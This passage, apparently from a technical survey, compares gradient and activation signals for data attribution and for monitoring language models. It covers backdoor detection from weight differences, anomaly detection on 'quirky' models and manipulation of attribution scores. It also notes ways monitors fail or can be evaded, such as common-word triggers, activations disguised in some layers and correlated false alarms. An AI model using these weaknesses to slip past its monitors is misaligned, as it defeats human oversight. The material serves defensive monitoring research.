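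Steele (2026) provides the most direct test in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*. Steele fine-tuned six models, including Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each tracked example had labels from 100 people. Examples with more disagreement among labelers tended to have higher average loss over training, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.42 for the Qwen models. Ranking examples by average loss almost exactly reversed the ranking by cartography's confidence, so the two probes measure nearly the same thing.

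With LoRA, the loss on the most disputed examples rose during training, although their gradients were about 3.9 times as long as those of undisputed examples. A large would-be update therefore doesn't mean the model will learn the example, because updates from the rest of the data may counteract it. With full fine-tuning, the loss on disputed examples fell. Steele attributes the difference to LoRA's limited rank. But Steele used the same learning rate for both, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the adapters may not have trained enough to fit the disputed examples.

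### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how training on one example affects the loss on another. Each time training uses example z, the loss on another example z′ changes slightly, and the sum of these changes is z's influence on z′. If each step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the loss on z′ over the whole run.

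Recording every step is impractical, so their method, *TracIn*, estimates the sum from k saved checkpoints θᵢ with learning rates ηᵢ:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)ᵀ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Each term in TracIn's sum is the one-step prediction from the section on comparing updates. TracIn doesn't need a Hessian or a converged model. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example, which may be almost nothing if the dataset contains a second copy, but TracIn credits both copies with the learning they caused.

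An example's influence on itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, which tends to be large for mislabelled examples. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most plausible wrong class. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking by self-influence contained more than 80% of these errors, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer. The errors found varied by checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th and more emphasis on trucks at the 150th.

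The formula also works for an input that was never in the training data. It estimates what would have happened if training had used that input at each checkpoint. A monitor with access to checkpoints could therefore compare the updates the input would have caused at several stages of training.

### Saturation

*Saturation* is the fading of gradients for well-learned inputs, such as input A. It can make a late checkpoint uninformative about what the model learned earlier. The next table shows the input (1, 0), with label 1, as the first weight of the two-weight classifier grows. The last column leaves out the learning rate.

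| Checkpoint | First weight | Probability of label | Gradient length | Contribution to self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Late | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |

The late checkpoint contributes less than a five-thousandth of the total. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly. But *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that people often use only the last checkpoint, because each additional one takes much more computation.

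Correcting for curvature helps a little. The curvature for this input is p(1 − p), which also shrinks, and dividing the squared gradient by it gives (1 − p)/p. At the late checkpoint this is 0.0067, compared with 0.000045 without the correction. The curvature there is also about 0.0067, and damping much larger than that would remove the benefit.

Saturation applies equally to harmful lessons, such as a backdoor. An input that would barely change the model in training may therefore still be harmful, because the model may have already learned the lesson.

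### Errors in following the path

TracIn also assumes that later training leaves the effect of an earlier step intact. A fuller formula follows that effect forward. If training uses z at step s and ends after step T − 1, the effect on z′ is approximately

η g′ᵀ(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1}) g

where g is the gradient of z at step s, g′ is the gradient of z′ at the end, and each H is the Hessian for one later batch. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the next step completely cancels the change along the first weight, while 37% of the change along the second survives after 100 steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that some early batches in pretraining have very little influence on the final weights.

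Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors in this formula. They skipped one example in one update, repeated the rest of training unchanged, and compared the result with the formula's estimate. They divided the errors into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the training procedure, approximations in the calculation, and hardware effects such as rounding. The hardware effects were small.

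The main mismatch was that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Deng and colleagues' correction, *AdamW-influence*, removes the example from the batch gradient and tracks the effect through Adam's two running averages and the weights. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects.

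| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every setting, but a correlation of 0.09 is still almost useless. The Llama model reached 0.67 only with a learning rate well below those common in fine-tuning.

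Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of it that needs no retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89 on two small image networks.

For choosing training data, the proposed remedy is to look only a few steps ahead. On handwritten digits, looking ahead 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. An auditor can't look only a few steps ahead, because an audit has to determine how an example affected the finished model, no matter how early in training it was used.

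### Stages in the model as a whole

A developer can also follow the whole model without choosing an example. *Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models whose Hessian has no inverse. Its *local learning coefficient* measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters around a checkpoint. To estimate it, an engineer disturbs the parameters at random, as in Bayesian influence functions, and measures how much the training loss rises:

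λ = nβ × (average loss after disturbance − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the training loss limits the disturbance. If the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint, with curvatures hⱼ, and a pull of strength γ keeps the parameters close to it, the formula becomes

λ = ½ Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + γ/(nβ))

This is half the effective dimension from the section on comparing updates, with γ/(nβ) as the damping. Without the pull, each curved direction adds ½, each direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, and each completely flat direction adds nothing. If the coefficient changes sharply between checkpoints while the loss barely moves, the model may be reorganising how it produces the same answers, but the coefficient doesn't identify what has changed.

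The *loss kernel* gives more detail, as a table of the loss covariances that Bayesian influence functions use, with an entry for every pair of examples. Comparing the table across checkpoints can show when two groups of examples start or stop depending on the same parameters. For example, the losses on sarcastic reviews might at first vary with those on other positive reviews and later stop doing so. Both measures require new sampling at every checkpoint, and the sampler settings must stay fixed so that a change in the sampler isn't mistaken for a stage in learning.

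### Monitoring with updates already applied

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights is the sum of all the updates from fine-tuning. Anyone can compute it if both models' weights are public, even without the training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to monitor new inputs.

1. Find the main directions of change in the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, and keep the 20 largest for each matrix.
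2. Run ordinary conversations through the model, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag a new input if the similarity for any token falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

They tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
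|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, a fifth type with several trigger words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93–100%, which leaves out the 67% result. They attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations. A different set of words gave a much better result. An attacker could exploit this by choosing common words as triggers. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the method caught 99–100% of triggered prompts. A detector based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations caught 12–97%, with a 2% false-alarm rate.

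The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If the inputs are all of the same kind, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so it would take 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate below 1%, although the actual rate can fall below that sooner. Widening the range after each alarm may let a second input with the same trigger pass, so an operator should have someone review a flagged input before adding it to the normal range.

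The same directions can help an auditor find out what fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe those with the most extreme similarities to each direction. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen 2.5's directions, but for only one of OLMo's and two of Llama 3.1's. When they gave each model 50 prompts that suited an emoji, 50% of Qwen's responses contained one, compared with 26% of OLMo's and 6% of Llama's. However, the directions aren't a reliable inventory of the training data. About 5–8% of the OLMo fine-tuning data they sampled concerned mathematics, but only 1.5% of OLMo's directions did. The audit can also find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

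## What gradients add to activations

Gradients did better than activations in some of the tests described so far and worse in others. They always take more computation, so a developer needs to know what the backward pass adds. Part of the answer comes from the structure of a linear layer, whose weight gradient contains the activations.

### Similarity of activations times similarity of errors

For a single token, the gradient for a linear layer is gaᵀ, where a is the activation entering the layer and g is the error passed back to it. To compare it with the gradient g′a′ᵀ from another input, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

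Σᵢⱼ (gᵢaⱼ)(g′ᵢa′ⱼ) = (Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ)(Σⱼ aⱼa′ⱼ) = (g·g′)(a·a′)

The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of their activations times the dot product of their errors. The same holds for cosine similarity, because each gradient's length is the length of its activation times the length of its error.

In the two-weight classifier, the activation is the input x and the error is p − y.

| Pair | Activations, dot product | Errors, product | Gradients, dot product |
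|---|---|---|---|
| A and D, true labels | 1 | −0.12 × 0.88 | −0.105 |
| A and D, classifier's own prediction as target | 1 | −0.12 × −0.12 | 0.014 |
| A and C, true labels | 0 | −0.12 × −0.50 | 0 |

The first two rows put numbers on the earlier point that only the labels distinguish A from D.

As the last row shows, the cosine between two tokens' gradients in a single layer is the cosine between their activations multiplied by the cosine between their errors. The error cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the gradient cosine can't be further from zero than the activation cosine. Its sign can change, so opposite activations with opposite errors give similar gradients. Tokens with similar activations can therefore have very different gradients, but tokens whose activations are at right angles can't have similar ones. In a deep network, every layer contributes to the similarity, so two tokens'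 gradients can still be similar overall when their activations are at right angles in some layers.

For texts with many tokens, the dot product becomes

Σₜ Σₛ (gₜ·g′ₛ)(aₜ·a′ₛ)

where t runs over the tokens of one text and s over those of the other. This is a comparison of activations in which the errors decide how much each pair of tokens counts, and whether it counts for or against similarity. A detector that averages activations over tokens gives every pair the same weight.

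### Where new information could come from

A gradient is a fixed function of the input, the target and the parameters. The parameters are the same for every input, so only the target can add information that isn't already in the input. In a training set it often does, because a person or another model supplied the label. A monitor of live requests usually has no such label. It can use the model's own prediction as the target, but that follows from the input, or a fixed reply such as "Sure", but that is the same for every input. The gradients that Kamat and colleagues use to detect hallucinations therefore contain only information that someone could, in principle, work out from the question and the model.

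A response the model has already written adds information beyond the prompt, because its words may have been sampled partly at random. But a probe can use the response too, so this gives gradients no advantage.

Gradients can still make existing information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Computation can therefore create usable information even though it adds none in the classical sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same idea to features computed from data, which can be easier to learn from than the data itself. The backward pass likewise does some calculations that a linear probe can't.

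Suppose a model works out a careful answer u and a careless answer v to every question, and a switch s selects one of them:

output = su + (1 − s)v

The switch, s, is 1 for the careful answer and 0 for the careless one. A probe that reads only u and v can't be used to predict which answer the model will use. The gradient of the output with respect to u is s, so it shows the choice. But s is itself an activation, and a probe can read it without a backward pass, so the gradient helps mainly when nobody knows where in the network s is.

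### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

The non-profit research group EleutherAI tested this idea on "quirky" language models, which behave much like the example. It fine-tuned them to answer accurately when a prompt named a character like Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it named one like Bob. When Bob's rule happens to be right, the model gives a normal answer for an abnormal reason, as in ARC's original problem.

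In an earlier version, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each type of character. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and the 12 remaining names of each type.

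The gradient-based detectors used *attribution patching*, which estimates how the output would change if someone replaced part of the model's activations. For each attention head, the estimate is

effect ≈ (average activation − actual activation) · gradient of (score for "Yes" − score for "No")

The gradient here is taken with respect to activations, and the quantity being differentiated is the same for every question. It isn't the update the model would make if it trained on the input, and by the argument above, it adds no information about the input. The table compares it with activations on Mistral 7B, using results from a longer EleutherAI report. The activation detector measures how far an input lies from the average of the trusted inputs, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The attribution detector checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted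 neighbours.

| Questions | Activations, AUROC | Attribution, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Populations of cities | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.568 | 0.925 |

Detectors averaged 0.871 with activations and 0.849 with attribution over all the datasets, including two on which every method did poorly. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions as a batch, activations reached 0.936 and the best gradient-based method reached 0.864. The length of each head's gradient was the weakest signal in that setting, at 0.688. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

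The difference between the averages is small compared with other sources of variation. Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.816 instead of 0.871 for the same activation detector on Mistral, which puts it slightly below attribution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best activation detector averaged 0.762 and the best gradient-based one 0.737.

In the last row of the table, activations were close to guessing and attribution was not, which is more interesting than the averages. The Llama experiments can't confirm this result, because the model hadn't learned to treat the two characters differently on the hard questions of this type. But the detailed results on Mistral fit the idea of a switch. If both characters would give the same answer, flipping the switch doesn't change the output, so the attribution detector should do better when their answers differ. It did on five of the six datasets in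 the table, and on the sixth it scored perfectly in both cases. For city populations, its AUROC was 0.97 when the answers differed and 0.86 when they agreed.

Combining the two methods did worse on average than using activations alone, even though the methods failed on different datasets. EleutherAI tried joining the two sets of features, which gave a mean of 0.850, and averaging the two scores, which gave 0.843. On the sentence questions, joining the features gave 0.468, worse than either signal alone. Averaging the scores gave 0.909 there, but lost accuracy on datasets where activations had been nearly perfect. An operator could have done better by picking the right signal for each dataset, but that requires examples of the anomaly.

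### Activations for detection, gradients for intervention

Drechsel and Herbold, who found that gradient directions worked better for changing a model's behaviour, also measured detection. They compared activations, activation gradients and parameter gradients on the same 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising gender, emotion, the language of a text, and which of two names a sentence refers to. They scored the direction obtained from each signal on detection and intervention. The detection score is the lowest of several measures, including the AUROC against neutral text, so a direction must do well on all of them to score well. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the target word when they push the model both ways along the direction, without noticeably damaging its general language ability.

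On Mistral 7B, activations had the highest average detection score, and gradients had the highest intervention scores. The results cover eight tasks for which the study also trained a *logistic probe*, an ordinary linear classifier, on the activations.

| Task | Activations | Activation gradients | Parameter gradients | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
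| Emotion | 89.4 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Singular or plural pronoun | 94.3 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Country of a city | 99.9 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Language of a text | 91.4 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Value stored under a key | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Religion | 94.9 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Which name a sentence refers to | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| *Average detection score* | 96.2 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 99.1 |
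| *Average intervention, percentage points* | 11 | 21 | 19 | 11 |

Activations lead on this model only because of one task, language identification. Without it, the averages are 96.9 for activations and 97.4 for each kind of gradient. Across the five models with these results, activations lead by about six points with that task and by two or three without it. The study's title is therefore a fair summary of the averages, but gradients were nearly as good at detecting most of these concepts.

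The failure on languages probably comes from the target. In one example, the target is the English word "book" and the alternative is its translation. The gradient reflects the model's error on that word, which changes from one example to the next, while the activations represent the language of the whole sentence.

The activation methods also have an easier task in this comparison. To detect gender in a sentence that continues with "she", they have to read the activations at "she" itself, as the first section explained, while the gradient methods stop one word earlier and use "she" as the target. The activation methods are therefore reading a word already in the text, which is different from predicting what a model will write.

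The logistic probe was better at detection than every other method, but in the task with two names it changed the probability of the right name by only 2 percentage points, while parameter gradients changed it by 42. A probe only needs a direction that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses that direction to choose its next word. The gradient measures the effect on the next word, so it is better suited to changing behaviour.

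### What separates the wins from the losses

Gradients outperform activations most clearly because they include the target. When someone is looking for wrong labels, for example, the gradient includes the label, which the input's activations lack. This doesn't explain the early lead of Wang and colleagues' gradient fingerprints, because the activation clusters they were compared with also came from the written response. That lead, which had disappeared by step 20 of training, must therefore come from gradients making the same information easier to use.

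Gradients may also add information when a model's activations have been disguised. The loss traces of Keenan and colleagues beat every activation detector on a backdoored model fine-tuned to hide its activations. A plausible explanation is that a triggered input has to produce a different output, so even if fine-tuning disguises one layer, a difference must appear later, and the backward pass carries it back to earlier layers. But the fine-tuning disguised only the final token's activations in eight of the model's 26 layers, and at least three of the four activation detectors read those same eight layers. Testing detectors on the other layers would show whether the backdoor was hidden from activation detectors in general or only from these ones.

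The number of labelled examples should matter too. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can perfectly separate almost any 32 training examples, however they are labelled, so its success on new examples depends on how training constrains it. Gradients may help when labels are few by emphasising the parts of the activations that affect the output. With many labels, a probe can learn which parts matter without them. That would fit the success of GradSafe with four reference prompts and of Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor with 133,000 labelled attempts. It doesn't fit EleutherAI's tests, where gradients had no consistent advantage even though there were no labelled anomalies.

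The difference between EleutherAI's results and those of Keenan and colleagues may instead come from curvature. Neither group's detectors used labelled anomalies, but attribution patching uses the raw activation gradient. Comparing loss traces gives more weight to directions that barely affect the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues could test this explanation by running a plain gradient comparison on their backdoored models with the same targets. If that comparison did no better than the activation detectors, the curvature correction would explain why comparing loss traces worked better.

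There is little evidence that model size determines how well these signals work. Activations were better at detection on average across Drechsel and Herbold's ten models, and loss traces worked about as well at 8 billion parameters as at 2 billion. Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on Mistral with both kinds of signal, though the two models are almost the same size. None of these studies tested a frontier model.

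### A fair comparison

A fair test would give both signals the same text. If the gradient uses the model's response as its target, the probe should read the whole response, including its last word. The factorisation also suggests which versions to compare:

| Detector's input | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Is confidence enough? |
| Activations a | What does the forward pass already show? |
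| Errors g | Does the backward pass help by itself? |
| a and g side by side | Do both factors help together? |
| Weight gradient gaᵀ | Does multiplying them add anything? |

Every version should use the same labelled examples, type of classifier and number of compressed features. The number of labels should vary, perhaps from 16 to several thousand, because an advantage that disappears with more labels is useful only for rare faults.

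A researcher comparing activations with gradients should try the same number of settings for each and choose among them on data kept separate from the final test. In Drechsel and Herbold's study, using the best single layer instead of all layers raised detection scores by about 0.10 for activations, 0.14 for parameter gradients and 0.21 for activation gradients. Tuning the layer for only one signal could therefore reverse which one scores higher.

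Comparing methods at equal computation matters most for the slowest ones. Keenan and colleagues' detector needs 12 seconds for one input to the smaller language model. In that time, an operator could read the activations at every layer and token or ask another language model to review the exchange. The comparison should include the best detector that runs in that time.

Finally, the researcher should measure what gradients add to a good activation detector, which may differ from how well they do alone:

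gain = loss with activations − loss with activations and gradients

The benefit of adding gradients is the reduction in the detector's cross-entropy loss on new inputs. Suppose the loss is 0.40 with activations alone, 0.45 with gradients alone and 0.36 with both. Gradients are the weaker signal, but adding them to activations still reduces the loss by 10%. Adding gradients would never hurt an ideal classifier, which could ignore a useless signal, but a real one can overfit the extra features and get worse. This may have happened when EleutherAI combined the two sets of features for the sentence questions.

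The gain from combining detectors can be large. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85, bell-shaped scores and independent errors would reach about 0.94 together. EleutherAI's signals had roughly those average AUROCs, but combining them brought no improvement. Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the AUROCs of the two kinds of detector across datasets and layers. The gain depends on whether the detectors make mistakes on the same questions, which this correlation doesn't show.

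The researcher also needs a control, because almost any extra features might help a little. Activations from another layer are a good choice because they require no backward pass. If they reduce the loss as much as gradients do, the operator should use them instead.

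## Testing the signal before relying on it

A gradient signal can outperform activations in a study and still fail in use. It may only be measuring text length, or it may raise a hundred false alarms for every real one. It makes sense to check simple explanations such as length first, because a signal that only measures length doesn't need a causal test.

### Length, loss, format and topic

Response length is the easiest difference to overlook. Xia and colleagues observed that token-averaged gradients shrink as responses get longer. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a study of how to choose one model to teach another, reports that the gradient norm falls roughly in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of tokens. At that rate, a 50-token response has a gradient norm about 1.8 times that of a 1,000-token response. If the faulty responses in a test are mostly short and the normal ones mostly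 long, the gradient norm will separate them even if it contains no information about the fault.

An engineer can correct for input length by regression. Suppose the gradient lengths of ordinary inputs follow 4/ln T, where T is the number of tokens, so the expected length is 1.34 at 20 tokens and 0.67 at 400. A 20-token input with a gradient of 1.35 is then normal, while a 400-token input with a gradient of 1.0 is 50% above expectation, although its raw score is lower. The engineer should fit the trend to ordinary inputs only, because including faulty ones could remove part of the effect they are looking for.

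Dividing a score by the number of tokens doesn't always remove the influence of length. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) ranks training responses by a score that can be summed or averaged over tokens. On a dataset of malicious responses, the score's correlation with length was 0.18 when summed and −0.18 when averaged, so averaging replaced a slight bias toward long responses with an equally slight bias toward short ones. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in either version, so the ranking was not mainly a ranking by length.

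The model's overall loss needs the same treatment. Difficult text produces larger errors and therefore longer gradients, but the loss can be computed without a backward pass, so a gradient signal has to do better than the loss alone. But regressing out the loss can hide a real fault, such as a wrong label, that directly raises the loss. It's safer to report results with and without the correction.

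Matching is a simpler alternative to regression. It means calculating the AUROC within groups of inputs that have similar length and loss. Suppose 80 of 100 faulty inputs are long, 80 of 100 ordinary inputs are short, and a detector's score depends only on whether the input is long. Its AUROC is 0.80 over the whole set but 0.50, no better than chance, within each length group.

Format and topic are hard to reduce to a number, so the test data have to control for them. Testers can use pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, or test on topics and formats that the reference examples don't include. GradSafe did much worse on real conversations than on artificial ones, which suggests that an unrealistic comparison group can make a detector look much better than it is. For data attribution, Kowal and colleagues warn that scores based on single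 test examples can favour similar syntax over similar meaning, so an auditor can word the query in several ways and keep the training examples that score highly for most wordings.

Even a careful control can have unintended effects. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a model without the sentences that supported certain facts, the new model correctly answered some questions that the original had got wrong. They attribute this to competition between answers. For instance, removing mentions of Warsaw can make a model more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

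Finally, the engineer should shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, target and threshold. With 50 faulty and 50 ordinary inputs, a useless detector's AUROC has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 20 independent useless settings would score about 0.61. A real detector has to score higher than the same search does on shuffled labels.

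### Does the largest gradient mark the part that matters?

Once a signal has passed these controls, an engineer may want to know which part of the model is responsible for the behaviour. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested whether the largest gradients identify that part, using small transformers with 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks. The transformers learned to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of 8 to 11. For each of the 20 components, Ye measured the average size of the weight gradient, then replaced the component's output with its average value and recorded how far accuracy fell.

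| Task | Rank correlation, output replaced by its average | Rank correlation, output replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Ye calls this mismatch the *gradient-causal gap*. The sorting results also ranged from 0.64 in one training run to −0.18 in another. Components in the second layer tended to have large gradients but little effect when removed, while heads in the last layer tended to have small gradients and a large effect.

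The two-weight classifier shows how this can happen. For an input with both features present, (1, 1), and label 1, weights of (6, 0) and weights of (3, 3) both give a score of 6 and a probability of 0.9975. The two classifiers therefore have the same gradient, (−0.0025, −0.0025), which is tiny because the output is saturated. But setting the first weight to zero lowers the probability to 0.50 in the first classifier and only to 0.95 in the second, where the other weight still contributes 3 to the score. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to each weight, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

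Ye found redundancy of this kind in the sorting networks. Removing one high-gradient, low-effect attention head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing these heads together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint effect with the effect of removing a single head. Each network had about 3.5 such heads, so their separate effects add up to a fall of about 11 points. The joint effect is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

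Ye measured only the average size of gradients, and only in tiny networks. The results are evidence against using gradient size alone to decide which component to repair, remove or monitor, but not against using gradients as detectors, because the study didn't test whether their direction can distinguish one input from another.

A better causal test changes the suspected component or direction and compares the result with changes of the same size elsewhere. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, did this with rewordings that made the language model Qwen3-32B switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. They shifted the activations in one attention layer back towards those for the original wording. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while shifts in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts.

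A second experiment checked whether the shift only pushed the model towards a particular answer letter. Shifts taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148 cases, compared with 16 of 37 for the matching shift. The shift therefore contained information about the question itself. This limits its use for monitoring, because a monitor would need the question's original wording to calculate it.

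### Comparing the forecast with a real step

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small step, but an actual training step may be larger. To check the prediction, an engineer can copy the model, apply one update with the intended optimizer and learning rate, and measure how the loss changes on a fixed set of inputs. The table shows this check for the two-weight classifier, where the prediction is how much a step on D raises the loss on A.

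| Learning rate | Forecast rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.0109 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 6.68 |

The forecast is good at the first learning rate, a third too low at the second and useless at the third. Halving a small step should cut the error to about a quarter. If it doesn't, the step may still be too large, or the code may contain a mistake such as a wrong sign or a different target. The step can also be so small that changes to the weights disappear in rounding, because the common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Running the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic mostly avoids this.

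Hu and colleagues found a similar failure with activations. They used a gradient to estimate how much each rewording would reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. In Qwen3-32B, this estimate was worse at predicting which answers would become wrong (AUROC 0.683) than the model's original preference alone (0.869). Recalculating the gradient at several points along a change to the activations described that change better than a single gradient did, but it still didn't account for the full effect of rewording the question, which also changes other parts of the computation. An engineer can likewise recalculate a weight gradient at several points along a training step.

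### When faults are rare

Even an accurate forecast can make a poor alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are anomalous, and a gradient monitor detects 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, s is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or roughly one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary inputs.

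A small test can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarms on N independent ordinary inputs, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. A test with no false alarms on 1,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million inputs. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs with no false alarms.

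The two-stage screening that Keenan and colleagues suggest can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the first stage, which takes little compute, detects 98% of anomalies, also with a 1% false alarm rate, and the two stages make independent errors. The first stage sends 98 anomalies and 9,999 ordinary inputs to the gradient monitor, which catches 93 of the anomalies and raises about 100 false alarms, so 48% of the final alarms are for real anomalies.

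The saving in computation is just as large. Keenan and colleagues measured a time of 12 seconds per input for their detector on a 2-billion-parameter model. At that rate, screening every input would take 139 days on one processor, while screening only the flagged ones would take about 34 hours.

However, independence is a strong assumption. A weight gradient includes the activations as a factor, so an unusual language or format may confuse both monitors. The next table varies the correlation between their false alarms on ordinary inputs but keeps their misses independent.

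| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms after both stages | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 7.9% |
| 0.3 | 3,070 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the false alarms by eleven. The operator therefore needs to measure the second monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs that the first has flagged. That rate could be 30% even if the second monitor's rate on random traffic is 1%, and the second stage would then remove far fewer false alarms than expected.

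Correlated misses have a milder effect. If both monitors tend to miss the same anomalies, the second misses fewer of those the first passes on, and the number caught can rise from 93 to as many as 95. But the first monitor's 98% catch rate is an average over known attacks, so it may not hold for inputs designed to evade that monitor.

### Interference with attribution scores

These calculations assume that nobody is trying to influence the scores, but people have a reason to try once a score determines who gets paid or blamed. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024) studied systems that pay data suppliers according to their measured contribution. One attack used knowledge of the kind of data involved and raised the attacker's payment by at least 200%. Another exploited the tendency of many methods to give unusual examples high scores, and raised the payment by 185%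 to 643%. The tests covered image classification and text generation.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrates attacks on influence functions. Some raise the scores of chosen examples, while others distort scores more broadly to make a later model less fair.

Checking the finished model's accuracy may not reveal such manipulation. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) examined *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They found that one participant could substantially raise its own measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. The attack evaded defences that look for updates of unusual size or direction. It also changed how credit was divided among the honest participants, usually at their expense. Many of the contribution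 scores measure how much a participant's updates improve the model, so the weakness is not limited to influence functions.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports a claim about the data and ignore negative results from others. This would be harder if auditors fixed the method, query and damping before seeing any scores and published results from more than one kind of method.

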